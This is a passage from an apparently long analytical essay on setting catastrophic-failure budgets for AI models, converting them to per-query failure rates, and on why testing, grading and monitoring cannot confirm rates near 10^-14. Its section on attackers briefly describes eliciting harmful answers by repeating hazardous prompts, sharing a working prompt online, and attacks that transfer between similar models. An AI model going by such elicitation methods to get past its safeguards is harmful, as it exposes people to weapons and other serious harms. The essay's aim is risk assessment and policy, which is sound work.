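Koessler and colleagues also want risk limits to guide capability limits, but they trust risk estimates less. They would have a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out how a model's capabilities could lead to harm, and finally estimate the level of capability at which the risk would become too high. Reaching that level, the capability threshold, would trigger extra safeguards. Because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, they think the risk limit should inform the threshold without determining it. They also worry that a strict numerical limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates. One way to prevent this, they suggest,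 is to ask different assessors about different stages of an attack, which makes it harder for any one of them to steer the overall estimate.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to carry out such a calculation for cyberattacks and biological weapons. For each route to harm, labelled j, they define the expected harm per year as

E[H_j] = N_j × P_j × h_j

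Here N_j is the number of attempts per year (not the number of queries), P_j is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h_j is the harm from each success. They calculate this with and without AI, take the difference for each route, and add up the differences.

For cyberattacks, they started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. They calculated that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, would add about $68 billion. To bring the addition below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of the public level. They chose many of the inputs by judgement, and the actual cost of cybercrime could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Nearly three quarters of the added harm comes from phishing and other common crimes, so the result is of little use for setting a budget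 for mass death.

They produced no number for biological weapons. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that no record exists from which to estimate the number of attempts, the success rate or the death toll. Experts can estimate each stage, but nobody can check their estimates against real outcomes.

Tests of AI models don't fill the gap either. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers a biological attack from start to finish, still distinguishes between the best models and has been validated across companies. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest. Access to two successive models improved participants' scores by factors of 1.82 and 1.97, just short of the company's warning level of 2, but the next model seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results came without margins of error, so the differences may be noise. Biological weapons are among the most likely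 ways for an AI failure to kill millions of people, but developers cannot yet calculate how much of a failure budget a model's biological risk would use.

### What laws and companies say now

Lawmakers have defined how much harm counts as catastrophic but have not set an acceptable probability for it. New York's RAISE Act uses essentially the same threshold as California's SB 53: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. Each company writes its own framework, so developers are not held to a common limit on risk.

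AI companies' safety frameworks contain almost no probabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve companies' frameworks and found that none stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither company says what chance of such an event it would accept. Google DeepMind explicitly declined to set acceptance criteria for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Almost none of the companies described seeking outside guidance or public input on how much risk to tolerate.

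A company can choose a tolerance for catastrophic failures without knowing the true risk, even if it is right that the risk is too hard to measure for any published figure to be precise. Campos and colleagues add that companies already choose a tolerance whenever they decide which safeguards are sufficient, though outsiders can't see what it is.

Levy and Perl (2026) propose in *Bounding the Black Box* that a public authority, rather than the developer, choose and announce the acceptable failure probability and the conditions in which it applies. The developer would then have to show, using a statistical method called RoMA, that the system's failure rate is no higher. In their main example, an automatic braking system for cars, the authority adopts aviation's limit of 10^-9 per hour. They compare choosing an acceptable failure probability to setting a speed limit, which implies accepting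 the deaths that still occur among drivers who obey it.

If the number is fixed in advance, a developer who fails the test can't decide afterwards that a higher rate was acceptable. Koessler and colleagues also prefer regulators to companies, because a company collects the revenue from a model while other people bear much of the risk. A regulator would still depend on developers to learn what their models can do and how people use them, and developers lack the intelligence that governments hold on terrorists and other attackers. Levy and Perl don't specify how the authority should choose its number, and ask only that the process be public and defensible to the people affected.

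### Sharing one budget

Suppose a government accepted 0.01 expected catastrophes over ten years from all AI models together. If five developers each released two models a year, the budget would be split among a hundred models, leaving 0.0001 for each. At a trillion queries per model, the permitted failure rate would be 10^-16 per query, compared with 10^-14 if a single model had the whole budget.

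Equal shares per model would encourage companies to release fewer models and use each one more heavily. Equal shares per developer would shrink whenever a new company entered the market. Dividing the budget in proportion to the number of queries would give most of it to the companies with the most users. The government could also auction the shares, as some governments do with permits to pollute, but then the richest companies would buy the right to endanger other people.

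Some catastrophes would involve more than one developer. For example, an attacker might use one company's model to plan an attack and another's to carry it out. Counting the failure against both companies' budgets would overstate the total risk, but that is a safer error than letting each company blame the other, which would leave the failure out of both budgets.

The budget also has to cover different kinds of harm. Levy and Perl give a formula for dividing a limit δ among several conditions of use:

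ω_1δ_1 + ω_2δ_2 + … ≤ δ

Each ω is the share of use under one condition, and each numbered δ is the failure rate allowed under that condition. In the running example, the overall limit δ is 10^-14 per query. If one query in 10,000 concerned dangerous biology and the regulator assigned half the budget to those queries, their limit would be 5 × 10^-11 per query. This is 5,000 times looser than the overall limit, but failures on all other queries would have to stay within the remaining half of the budget.

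Regulators can keep such shares separate or let developers trade between them. The FAA used to allow 30 expected casualties per million rocket launches from each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2016 it replaced these with a single limit of 100 per million. The total hardly changed, but a launch company could now offset a higher risk from debris with a lower one from toxic gas. Such trading requires a credible estimate for every hazard. Without one, an AI developer with a pooled budget could enter an optimistic guess for biological weapons and use it to justify more risk from another hazard.

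Any division also fails if one developer ignores it, since the others can't make up for a large excess by being more careful. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that Russell believes the heads of the main AI companies would all like to "disarm" but can't do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would replace them.

### Consent

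Imposing a risk on people can be justified if they have agreed to it. An airline passenger agrees by buying a ticket, and someone who uses a chatbot every day might be said to accept some risk too. But an engineered pandemic would also kill people who had never used AI. Russell told the news agency AFP that governments are letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", which he called a dereliction of duty.

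Requiring everyone's consent would give each of eight billion people a veto, and no power station or airline could operate under that rule. Democracies rely on elections, public consultations and courts instead. Russell seems to have a similar approach in mind, as he told NDTV that governments should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence".

That works reasonably well for a power station, because most of the people at risk live in the country whose government licensed it. But the leading American AI companies serve users worldwide, and a catastrophe could spread to any country. If a US regulator set the budget, about 96% of the people exposed would have no vote on it.

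## What failure rate per query does a budget imply?

A budget of 0.01 catastrophic failures over a year of use on the scale of ChatGPT allows a failure rate of about 10^-14 per query. This figure can mislead when one flaw causes many failures, or when people search for the flaw.

### From users to a rate

According to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), the company had 1.2 billion weekly users that September. Suppose each of them sends 20 queries a week, which is an assumption and not a measurement. Then

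1.2 × 10^9 users × 20 queries × 52 weeks ≈ 1.25 × 10^12 queries a year

This figure, rounded to 10^12, is the exposure N for a model in service for one year. A budget B of 0.01 again gives p = 10^-14, or 8 × 10^-15 without the rounding. If people sent five queries a week, p would be about 3 × 10^-14, and if they sent a hundred, about 1.6 × 10^-15. A bad forecast of use therefore shifts p by one or two powers of ten, while p itself is about fourteen powers of ten below 1.

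A person who sends 20 queries a week would need 96 billion years, about seven times the age of the universe, to send 10^14 queries. OpenAI's users together would send that many in 80 years.

The table gives the rates for stricter budgets at the same exposure. The last column assumes that each failure kills ten million people.

| Budget B | Failure rate per query at N = 10^12 | Deployments per expected catastrophe | Expected deaths per deployment |
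|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 10^-14 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 10^-4 | 10^-16 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 10^-8 | 10^-20 | 100 million | 0.1 |

The last row matches the looser of Stuart Russell's limits for human extinction, one in 100 million per year, provided that no other model shares the limit. When p is as small as 10^-20, a program that evaluates 1 − (1 − p)^N will return a risk of zero, because ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits and rounds 1 − p to exactly 1. Multiplying N by p avoids the error.

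### Starting from deaths, or from several kinds of failure

Suppose a regulator caps expected deaths at 1,000 and divides that cap by the number of people one failure would kill to get the budget B. If a failure would kill 100,000 people, B is 0.01 and the allowed failure rate is 10^-14 per query. If it would kill ten million, B is 10^-4 and the rate is 10^-16. If it would kill all eight billion people, B is 1.25 × 10^-7 and the rate is 1.25 × 10^-19.

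Real failures would vary in size, so the regulator needs to add up the expected deaths from failures of each size. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), a proposed system for monitoring and controlling the risk of a deployed AI, defines risk as expected harm, which is the probability of each outcome times its harm, summed over all outcomes. Suppose the regulator reserves half of the 1,000 deaths for failures that kill 100,000 people and half for extinction. The first half allows 0.005 failures, or 5 × 10^-15 per query. The second allows 6.25 × 10^-8 failures, or 6.25 × 10^-20 per query. The combined budget is about 0.005 failures, so anyone who saw only that total could easily overlook extinction, which accounts for half the expected deaths.

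The budget also has to cover every kind of failure. If a model could cause a catastrophe in ten ways, such as by helping to make a pathogen or attacking a power grid, an even split gives each kind 0.001 expected failures and a rate of 10^-15 per query. A developer who allowed each kind the full 10^-14 should expect ten times as many failures as the budget allows.

The split works even if the ten kinds of failure are linked. By Boole's inequality, the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. *Chance-Constrained Controller State and Reference Governor* (2020), a paper on automatic control, uses this rule to replace one overall limit on a system with a separate limit for each constraint. If two kinds of failure tend to happen together, the sum overstates the chance of any catastrophe, which is the safer error. But the list must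 be complete, because a kind of failure that nobody has thought of has no share of the budget and no limit.

### The same calculation for aircraft software

Rates this low are not peculiar to AI. Butler and Finelli derived their limit of 2.78 × 10^-15 per input, for a program that reads ten inputs a second, with the formula

p = −ln(1 − P)/(K × t)

where P is the permitted probability of failure during the mission (10^-9), K is the number of inputs per unit of time and t is the length of the mission (ten hours). The logarithm turns the probability of at least one failure into an expected number of failures. It makes almost no difference here, and with P = 0.01 and a trillion queries it changes the AI figure only from 10^-14 to 1.005 × 10^-14.

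The flight software matches the AI example even more closely over the life of a fleet. A thousand aircraft that each fly 100,000 hours would process 3.6 × 10^12 inputs at ten per second. At a failure rate of 2.78 × 10^-15 per input, the expected number of failures is 0.01. The flight software would therefore have the same lifetime budget as the AI model, with three to four times the exposure.

For a program that reads one input a minute, Butler and Finelli limit the failure probability per input to 1.67 × 10^-11. This is ten times their figure for a ten-hour mission because they apply the 10^-9 limit to each hour of operation instead of the whole mission. Each figure is correct for its own requirement, but using one in place of the other would produce a tenfold error.

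### Tokens, queries, sessions and tasks

A developer can state the failure rate p for any unit of use, and the choice of unit changes p but not the budget B. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that failure rates for different units are not interchangeable.

The table converts the running example into four units. Language models produce their answers one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. The answers in Broadwater's tests averaged about 300 tokens. The lengths of the session and the agent task are assumptions.

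| Unit | Number in the deployment | Permitted failure rate per unit | Lifetime budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token, 300 per answer | 3 × 10^14 | 3.3 × 10^-17 | 0.01 |
| Query | 10^12 | 10^-14 | 0.01 |
| Session of 5 queries | 2 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^-14 | 0.01 |
| Agent task of 50 queries | 2 × 10^10 | 5 × 10^-13 | 0.01 |

A company could make the same model look 15,000 times safer by quoting its failure rate per token instead of per agent task.

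The conversion assumes that each failure comes from a single query, which isn't always true. Someone who wanted to make a virus could ask thirty innocent-looking questions over a week. No single answer would count as a failure, but the thirty together might. To catch such harm, a developer has to measure failures per session or per user. Zhao adds that assessors must decide where a task begins and ends, what the model remembers between tasks, and how to count abandoned tasks.

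Agents pose a further difficulty when their memory or tools link one task to another. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the chance that a model completes its next n tasks without a failure. It assumes that the tasks are independent, and it excludes agents with such links. For linked tasks, a developer can still add up the expected failures, but can't multiply the success rates of single tasks to find the chance of a year without failure.

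### Dividing the budget unequally

An even division allows the same failure rate for a soup recipe as for a question about growing viruses. Bajaj argues that different uses of one model should have separate failure budgets, and gives the example of a financial firm. Its credit assistant handles 100,000 requests a month and may have 100 failures, weighted by severity. A customer chatbot with 500,000 requests may have 2,500, and an internal search tool with 50,000 may have 1,000. (Bajaj reports that two failures on credit decisions, with a combined weight of five, used up half of that month's budget. By the paper's own formula they used 5%.)

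The firm can tolerate more failures in search because a bad search result does less harm than a wrong credit decision. That reason doesn't apply to catastrophic failures, since ten million deaths are equally bad whichever use of the model causes them. A better reason for unequal shares is that some uses are harder to make safe, so a unit of permitted risk is worth more there.

Control engineers call this approach risk allocation. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) treats the total permitted risk as a limited resource and looks for the division that achieves the goal most efficiently. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) compares an even split over time with an optimised one, for a system with a permitted failure probability of 3%. The actual risk under the even split was far below 3%, which left much of the allowance unused.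 The optimised split came close to the limit without exceeding it.

For an AI model, dividing the budget unequally among queries has limited benefit. The earlier example gave half the budget to the one query in 10,000 that concerns dangerous biology. Giving those queries the whole budget would only double their failure rate limit, to 10^-10, and would require every other query to be perfectly safe.

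Any such division also depends on the mix of queries staying the same. If questions about dangerous biology rose tenfold, to one query in 1,000, they would cause ten times as many expected failures at the same failure rate per question. The mix has a similar effect on ordinary test scores. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions resembled the first test and 10% resembled the second, the model would fail on about 13% of them. With the proportions reversed, it would fail on about 41%.

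Banerjee and Raju divide a failure budget among parts of a system and over time. They set separate limits on the risks from a system's data, hardware and model, and allow a small probability, δ, that any of these risks exceeds its limit during the next T time steps. An even split gives each component a share of δ/(3T) at each step. If δ is 0.01 and a step is a week, each weekly share over a year is 6.4 × 10^-5. If each query is a step and there are a trillion queries, each share is 3.3 × 10^-15. Banerjee and Raju call the even split "easy to implement" but not necessarily efficient, and suggest varying the shares when better information is available.

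Their δ differs from a lifetime failure budget, although the arithmetic looks similar, because it limits the chance of at least one breach. A year with a thousand breaches therefore counts the same as a year with one. A breach means only that a risk rose above its limit, whether or not anyone was harmed. Their guarantee also requires the error in each estimated probability to be no larger than that step's share of δ. With one step per query, the monitoring system would have to estimate probabilities to within 3.3 × 10^-15, and dividing the budget does not make such precision possible.

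### When failures come together

Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a flaw in one copy is a flaw in all of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a few models now underpin applications in health care, finance and education, and that a fault in one can spread to every application built on it. Adding more copies as a check may not help. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on one model can all fail at once on the same input.

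Failures also cluster on particular inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) examined errors on questions built from templates with varying names, places and numbers. Names and places made little difference, but for some of the numbers, errors were heavily concentrated on a few values. If catastrophic failures cluster in the same way, a model could run safely for months, then fail when many people begin asking about one topic.

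Using models from different developers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Developers often train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones (distillation), and *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that this can pass on the larger model's exploitable defects unnoticed. Even programs written separately tend to fail together. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI coding agents had written using 23 models, and again found many shared failures.

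Clustering can separate the expected number of failures from the chance of any failure at all. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a flaw that would cause 10,000 catastrophic failures over its lifetime, and that it has no other way to fail. The expected number is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, which is 10,000 times the budget. The lifetime failure probability is only 1%. If the same expected number came from independent failures, at least one would be practically certain. The two quantities are always related in this way:

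expected number = P(at least one failure) × average number of failures when there is at least one

Clustering also changes when the risk arises. In this example the flaw, if present, causes one failure per 100 million queries. A model with the flaw that answers a trillion queries a year would have a 95% chance of failing within its first three hours. Almost all of the lifetime failure probability therefore falls on the first day, though further failures would occur during the rest of the year. Splitting the budget evenly over 52 weeks would badly misrepresent this risk.

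The developer would presumably withdraw the model once someone noticed the first catastrophe, so most of the 10,000 failures might never happen. The median time to detection among the real incidents in Bajaj's sample was 72 hours. The flaw would cause about 80 failures in that time, which lowers the expected number from 100 to 0.8, still 80 times the budget. People would notice mass deaths at once, but the deaths might come long after the query. Someone who got crucial advice on making a virus might need a year to produce and release it, and by then the model could have given the same help to thousands of others.

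### When someone is looking for the failure

The failure rate per query averages over ordinary use, but an attacker doesn't choose queries at random. Suppose that only one prompt makes a model fail catastrophically, and that ordinary users would type it once in 10^14 queries, so the model meets its budget. Then somebody posts the prompt online, and 500 people use it. The expected number of failures among them is 500, although the model hasn't changed.

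For deliberate misuse, it makes more sense to divide the budget by the number of attempts, as Anterola and colleagues do in their estimates of harm from cyberattacks. If a thousand people seriously tried to get help with a weapon during the deployment, a budget of 0.01 would allow each person a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The trillion harmless queries aren't counted, so a developer can't improve the result by attracting more harmless users.

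One in 100,000 is a billion times looser than 10^-14, but it has to cover everything one attacker does. If each prompt had that chance of success, a program that tried a million prompts would succeed about ten times on average. Repeating the same prompt can also work. When Broadwater repeatedly sent hazardous prompts to the small model Gemma, about 5.5% of its answers failed the safety test even with the randomness setting at zero, and about 7.6% did at a high setting. If every prompt failed 5.5% of the time, an attacker who repeated a prompt twenty times would have a 68% chance of at least one failure. In practice, some prompts fail much more often than others, and an attacker can concentrate on those.

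Attackers also learn from their failures and share what works. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes evidence that inputs designed to defeat one model can also defeat others with a similar structure, so an attack developed against one company's model may work on several others. Broadwater therefore presents the forecast of failures from query volume as a first approximation that does not model adaptive or hostile users. Zhao likewise treats security as separate from reliability, requiring its own analysis of who might attack and how.

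### Budgeting the number or the probability

The expected number of failures is the better quantity to limit when each failure does additional harm. Ten engineered epidemics would probably kill more people than one, but both outcomes count the same under a limit on the chance of at least one epidemic. The expected number also suits a budget that several models or companies share, because expected numbers add up exactly even when the failures are linked. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) raises the possibility that a fleet of AI agents could exceed a bank's risk tolerance even though each agent looks acceptable by itself. Adding up the agents' expected failures would reveal the excess.

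The lifetime failure probability is more suitable than the expected number of failures when the first failure does most of the damage or ends the deployment. For extinction the two are equal, because it can happen only once. For harms just short of extinction, using the expected number of failures can greatly overstate expected deaths. If each failure in the earlier example killed ten million people, multiplying by the expected 100 failures would give a billion expected deaths. But that example has only a 1% chance of any failure, so with eight billion people alive, expected deaths can't exceed 80 million.

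The running example limits the expected number of failures, which is more cautious than limiting the lifetime failure probability, since that probability can never exceed the expected number. When failures cluster, the limit on the expected number is much harder to meet. A developer would have to be 99.9999% sure that the model did not contain the flaw that causes 10,000 failures to keep the expected number within 0.01, but only 99% sure to keep the chance of any catastrophe at 1%.

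## Can testing show that a model meets that rate?

Ordinary testing can't confirm a failure rate of 10^-14 per query. A developer would need to run about 300 trillion test queries without one catastrophic failure, 300 times as many as the model in the running example will answer in its whole deployment. A very rich company could perhaps afford the computing, but it would also need a grader and a supply of test queries far better than any that exist.

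### The rule of three

Suppose a tester sends a model n queries, drawn independently from real use, and none leads to a catastrophic failure. If the failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The tester then looks for the rate at which a clean run would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 3/n. This means a model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through all n trials without failing. The probability that the model's rate is actually within that limit also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%. For 99% confidence,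 the limit is 4.6/n.

To show that a model meets a rate of 10^-14, a tester needs 3/10^-14 = 3 × 10^14 trials without a catastrophic failure. A model that only just met the limit would fail this test 95% of the time, because it would cause three catastrophic failures on average over that many trials. To have a 95% chance of passing, a model would need a true rate nearly 60 times lower than the limit.

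Current safety tests can only measure far higher rates. Broadwater's February 2026 study sent each of 90 prompts a hundred times and measured failure rates between 1.3% and 19.5% for Gemma and GPT-OSS, depending on the definition of failure. If a model had produced no failures in those 9,000 answers, the rule of three would have put its failure rate below about 1 in 3,000, which is 33 billion times higher than 10^-14. Even this bound overstates what the test shows, because a hundred answers to one prompt are weak evidence about other prompts. A model with no failures on the 90 prompts could still sometimes fail on 3% of similar prompts.

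Most benchmarks collect only one to three answers per prompt. When Broadwater did this, two models scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1 and looked almost equally safe. A prompt that draws a harmful answer one time in twenty will pass a three-answer check 86% of the time, but a hundred-answer check less than 1% of the time. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) therefore distinguishes how often a prompt fails in testing from its underlying chance of failure.

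When failures are rarer, 2,000 test runs per model typically produce none, according to *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026). By the rule of three, such a result shows only that the rate is below 0.15%. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* takes the view that simple random sampling needs too many samples to give tight estimates of rare failures. Showing five-nines reliability, or at most one failure in 100,000 answers, takes 300,000 trials without a failure by the same rule, and showing a rate of 10^-14 takes a billion times as many.

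### Three hundred deployments

The number of trials seems enormous because the exposure is enormous. But if the tester counts in whole deployments, the exposure cancels out. Since p = B/N,

n = 3/p = (3/B) × N

n/N = 3/B

Showing that a model meets a budget of 0.01 takes 300 deployments' worth of failure-free testing, whether the model will answer a thousand queries or a trillion. The budget allows one catastrophe per hundred deployments, and checking a rate that low requires observing several hundred deployments.

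The same holds when a developer divides the budget by attempts at misuse. With a thousand real attempts and the earlier limit of 1 in 100,000 for each, the tester needs 300,000 simulated attempts, again 300 times the real number. Each simulation has to cover everything a determined person might try over weeks or months. If one realistic simulation cost $10,000, the test would cost $3 billion.

A good record in service is also weak evidence that a model meets the rate. Even if a model answers its full trillion queries without a catastrophe, the rule of three puts the upper limit for a second, identical deployment at three expected catastrophes, 300 times the budget.

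### From a clean record to the next deployment

People usually want to know how likely it is that the next deployment will be safe, given the record so far. Bayesian statisticians answer this by assigning a probability to every possible failure rate in advance (the prior) and revising these probabilities as results come in.

Suppose the tester starts close to ignorance and treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean trials, the chance that the next m trials are also clean is

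(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

When m equals n and both are large, this probability is almost exactly one half, so a model that has safely answered a trillion queries has only an even chance of safely answering another trillion. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, reliability researchers at City University in London, drew attention to this result in 1993 in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

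If a model completes n test queries without a catastrophic failure, the chance that it also completes a lifetime of N queries without one is n/(n + N). For that chance to be 99%, n must be 99N, so the tester needs 99 clean lifetimes. Even then, there would be a 37% chance that the true failure rate was above 10^-14. It takes 300 clean lifetimes to reduce that chance to 5%.

A developer could fairly object that this prior is too pessimistic, since it gives a failure rate below 10^-14 a chance of only one in a hundred trillion. Other evidence may justify a more optimistic prior, but most of the final confidence would then come from that evidence, and any feasible amount of testing would add little.

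An assessor can also start from weaker assumptions, which requires more testing. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) consider an assessor who will state only how likely the failure rate is to fall into each of three ranges. They take those three probabilities from the prior that treats all rates as equally likely, then assume the worst-case distribution within the ranges. Under the full prior, 99% confidence that the next 46 uses of a system will be free of failures requires 4,602 clean trials, or about 100 for each future use. If the assessor states only the three probabilities, the requirement rises to between 39,000 and 47,000 trials, or roughly 850 to 1,000 for each future use. If the same ratio held for whole deployments, the number of clean lifetimes required would rise from 99 to nearly 1,000.

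### Life testing and repairs

Butler and Finelli worked out what such a test would involve for flight software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10^-9. Software at that limit fails once in 10^10 hours on average. The table shows the average time testers would wait for one failure.

| Copies running at once | Expected time to first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
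| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli added that such systems were so expensive that more than ten copies were rarely available, and that a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets a failure budget of 10^-9 per mission takes three billion missions without a failure, or 3.4 million years of testing with one copy.

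In practice, engineers repair each bug as they find it. A reliability growth model uses the falling failure rate to predict how reliable the program will be after the latest repair. Butler and Finelli fitted one to data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to get below the required rate of 2.78 × 10^-15. The last of these would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 10^14 test inputs, or 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. Across the six programs, the estimated time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

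AI developers work in a similar cycle, attacking a model, training away the weaknesses they find and attacking it again. Early rounds can remove common faults quickly. To reach a rate of 10^-14, though, developers would eventually have to find faults that appear about once in 10^14 queries. Finding each one would take about that many queries, unless they had a faster method than waiting for ordinary use to trigger it.

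Testing becomes practical when a system is seldom used and quick to test. If a program receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected test time drops to 16 days. A nuclear reactor's protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency, is closer to this case. One such system at Britain's Sizewell B power station had a target of no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. Showing this with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. Rushby (2009) writes in *Software Verification and System Assurance* that engineers have assessed a reactor protection system by random testing, and that the lowest failure rate they can feasibly measure this way is about 10^-4.

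### Cheap queries and parallel tests

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their earlier paper after 20 years and found that its basic message still held. Some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was required to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a limit a hundred times stricter than Sizewell B's. But computers had become much faster and cheaper, so engineers could run far longer simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini also corrected readers who thought they had set a universal limit at 10^-4 or 10^-5. The lowest rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and the money.

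AI seems well placed to benefit from this. A developer with enough computers could run ten million copies of a model at once, and the 10^10 hours that defeated Butler and Finelli would pass in six weeks. If each test query costs $0.001, including the grading, the bill is

3 × 10^14 × $0.001 = $300 billion

At Broadwater's lower prices, 11,250 graded answers would cost $0.95, so 3 × 10^14 would cost about $25 billion. That assumes answers of about 300 tokens, and a long agent task would cost far more.

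| Budget B | Clean lifetimes needed | Test queries at N = 10^12 | Cost at $0.001 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 300 | 3 × 10^14 | $300 billion |
| 10^-4 | 30,000 | 3 × 10^16 | $30 trillion |
| 10^-8 | 300 million | 3 × 10^20 | $300 quadrillion |

At a budget of 0.01, testing a model costs 300 times as much as answering every query it will ever receive, whatever the price of a query. A company whose computers handle a trillion queries a year would need 300 years to finish the test on those computers, or 300 times as many computers to finish in one year.

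Smaller tests are still worth paying for because they can rule out flaws that cause failures more often. In the earlier example, a flaw is 1% likely to be present and causes one catastrophic failure per 100 million queries. A test of 300 million queries would cost $300,000 and have a 95% chance of revealing the flaw if it were present. A clean result would reduce the chance of the flaw to about 0.05% and the expected number of catastrophes from 100 to 5, which is still 500 times the budget.

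Littlewood and Strigini warned that once tests become very long, other doubts limit what anyone can conclude from them, especially doubts about the equipment that runs the test and the "oracle", the procedure for deciding whether each result was correct.

### Errors in grading

Nobody can read 300 trillion answers, so another AI model would have to grade them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates the bias from grading errors with an example grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. With that grader, a model that got everything wrong would score 30%.

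For safety tests, suppose that a share θ of the answers are real failures. The grader flags a fraction q of those and wrongly flags a fraction f of the safe answers. Then

measured rate = qθ + f(1 − θ)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) rearranges this equation to recover the true rate, a method that statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (measured rate − f)/(q − f)

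The correction works well when failures are common. But suppose the grader wrongly flags one safe answer in a million. Over 3 × 10^14 trials, it would raise 300 million false alarms, while a model at the limit would produce about three real failures. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that when real cases are rare, the bias depends mainly on f/θ, the ratio of the false-alarm rate to the true failure rate, which here is 100 million. To subtract the expected false alarms, the tester would need to know f to within about 10^-14, which would take at least as many human-checked answers as there were trials in the original test.

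In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) have people label a small set of answers, use those labels to estimate the grader's error rates, and make the pass mark stricter to allow for the remaining uncertainty. This is a sensible way to certify a model when the permitted failure rate is well above the uncertainty in the grader's error rate, but a small set of labels can't provide the precision that a failure rate of 10^-14 requires.

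A developer could instead have people or stronger models check every alarm. This would take extra work and would remove the false alarms, but it wouldn't find the failures that the grader missed. If the grader misses half of all failures at random, the tester can compensate by running twice as many trials. But extra trials don't help if the grader misses every failure of one kind, perhaps because only a virologist would recognise the danger.

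Broadwater's grader, a small OpenAI model, labelled 72,620 answers, and Broadwater checked a random 100 of them by hand. Even if all 100 labels were correct, the rule of three would only show that the grader's error rate is likely below 3%. The grader labelled 1.3% of answers from GPT-OSS, the safer of the two models, as harmful, so checking 100 labels can't rule out that grading errors account for much of that figure.

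### Test queries that differ from real ones

The rule of three also assumes that test queries come from the operational distribution, the mix of inputs that the model will meet in real use. Rushby requires the chance of selecting each test case to match exactly its chance of occurring in operation. A small mismatch hardly affects a measured failure rate of 5%, but it can determine whether a model appears to meet a limit of 10^-14. Suppose that one real query in ten billion belongs to a type that the test set lacks, and the model fails catastrophically on one in a thousand of those. These failures add 10^-13 to the failure rate per query, which is ten times the limit, but the tester would never see them however long the test ran.

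It is also unclear where 300 trillion realistic queries would come from. A service that receives a trillion queries a year would need 300 years of logs. Repeating the same queries would show how much the model's answers vary, but not how it handles questions nobody has asked yet. Another AI model could write new queries, but they would differ from what people actually ask, especially for the strange requests that matter here. The mix of real queries will also change during the deployment, as users find new purposes for the model and attackers learn from each other.

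### Simulated harm and updated models

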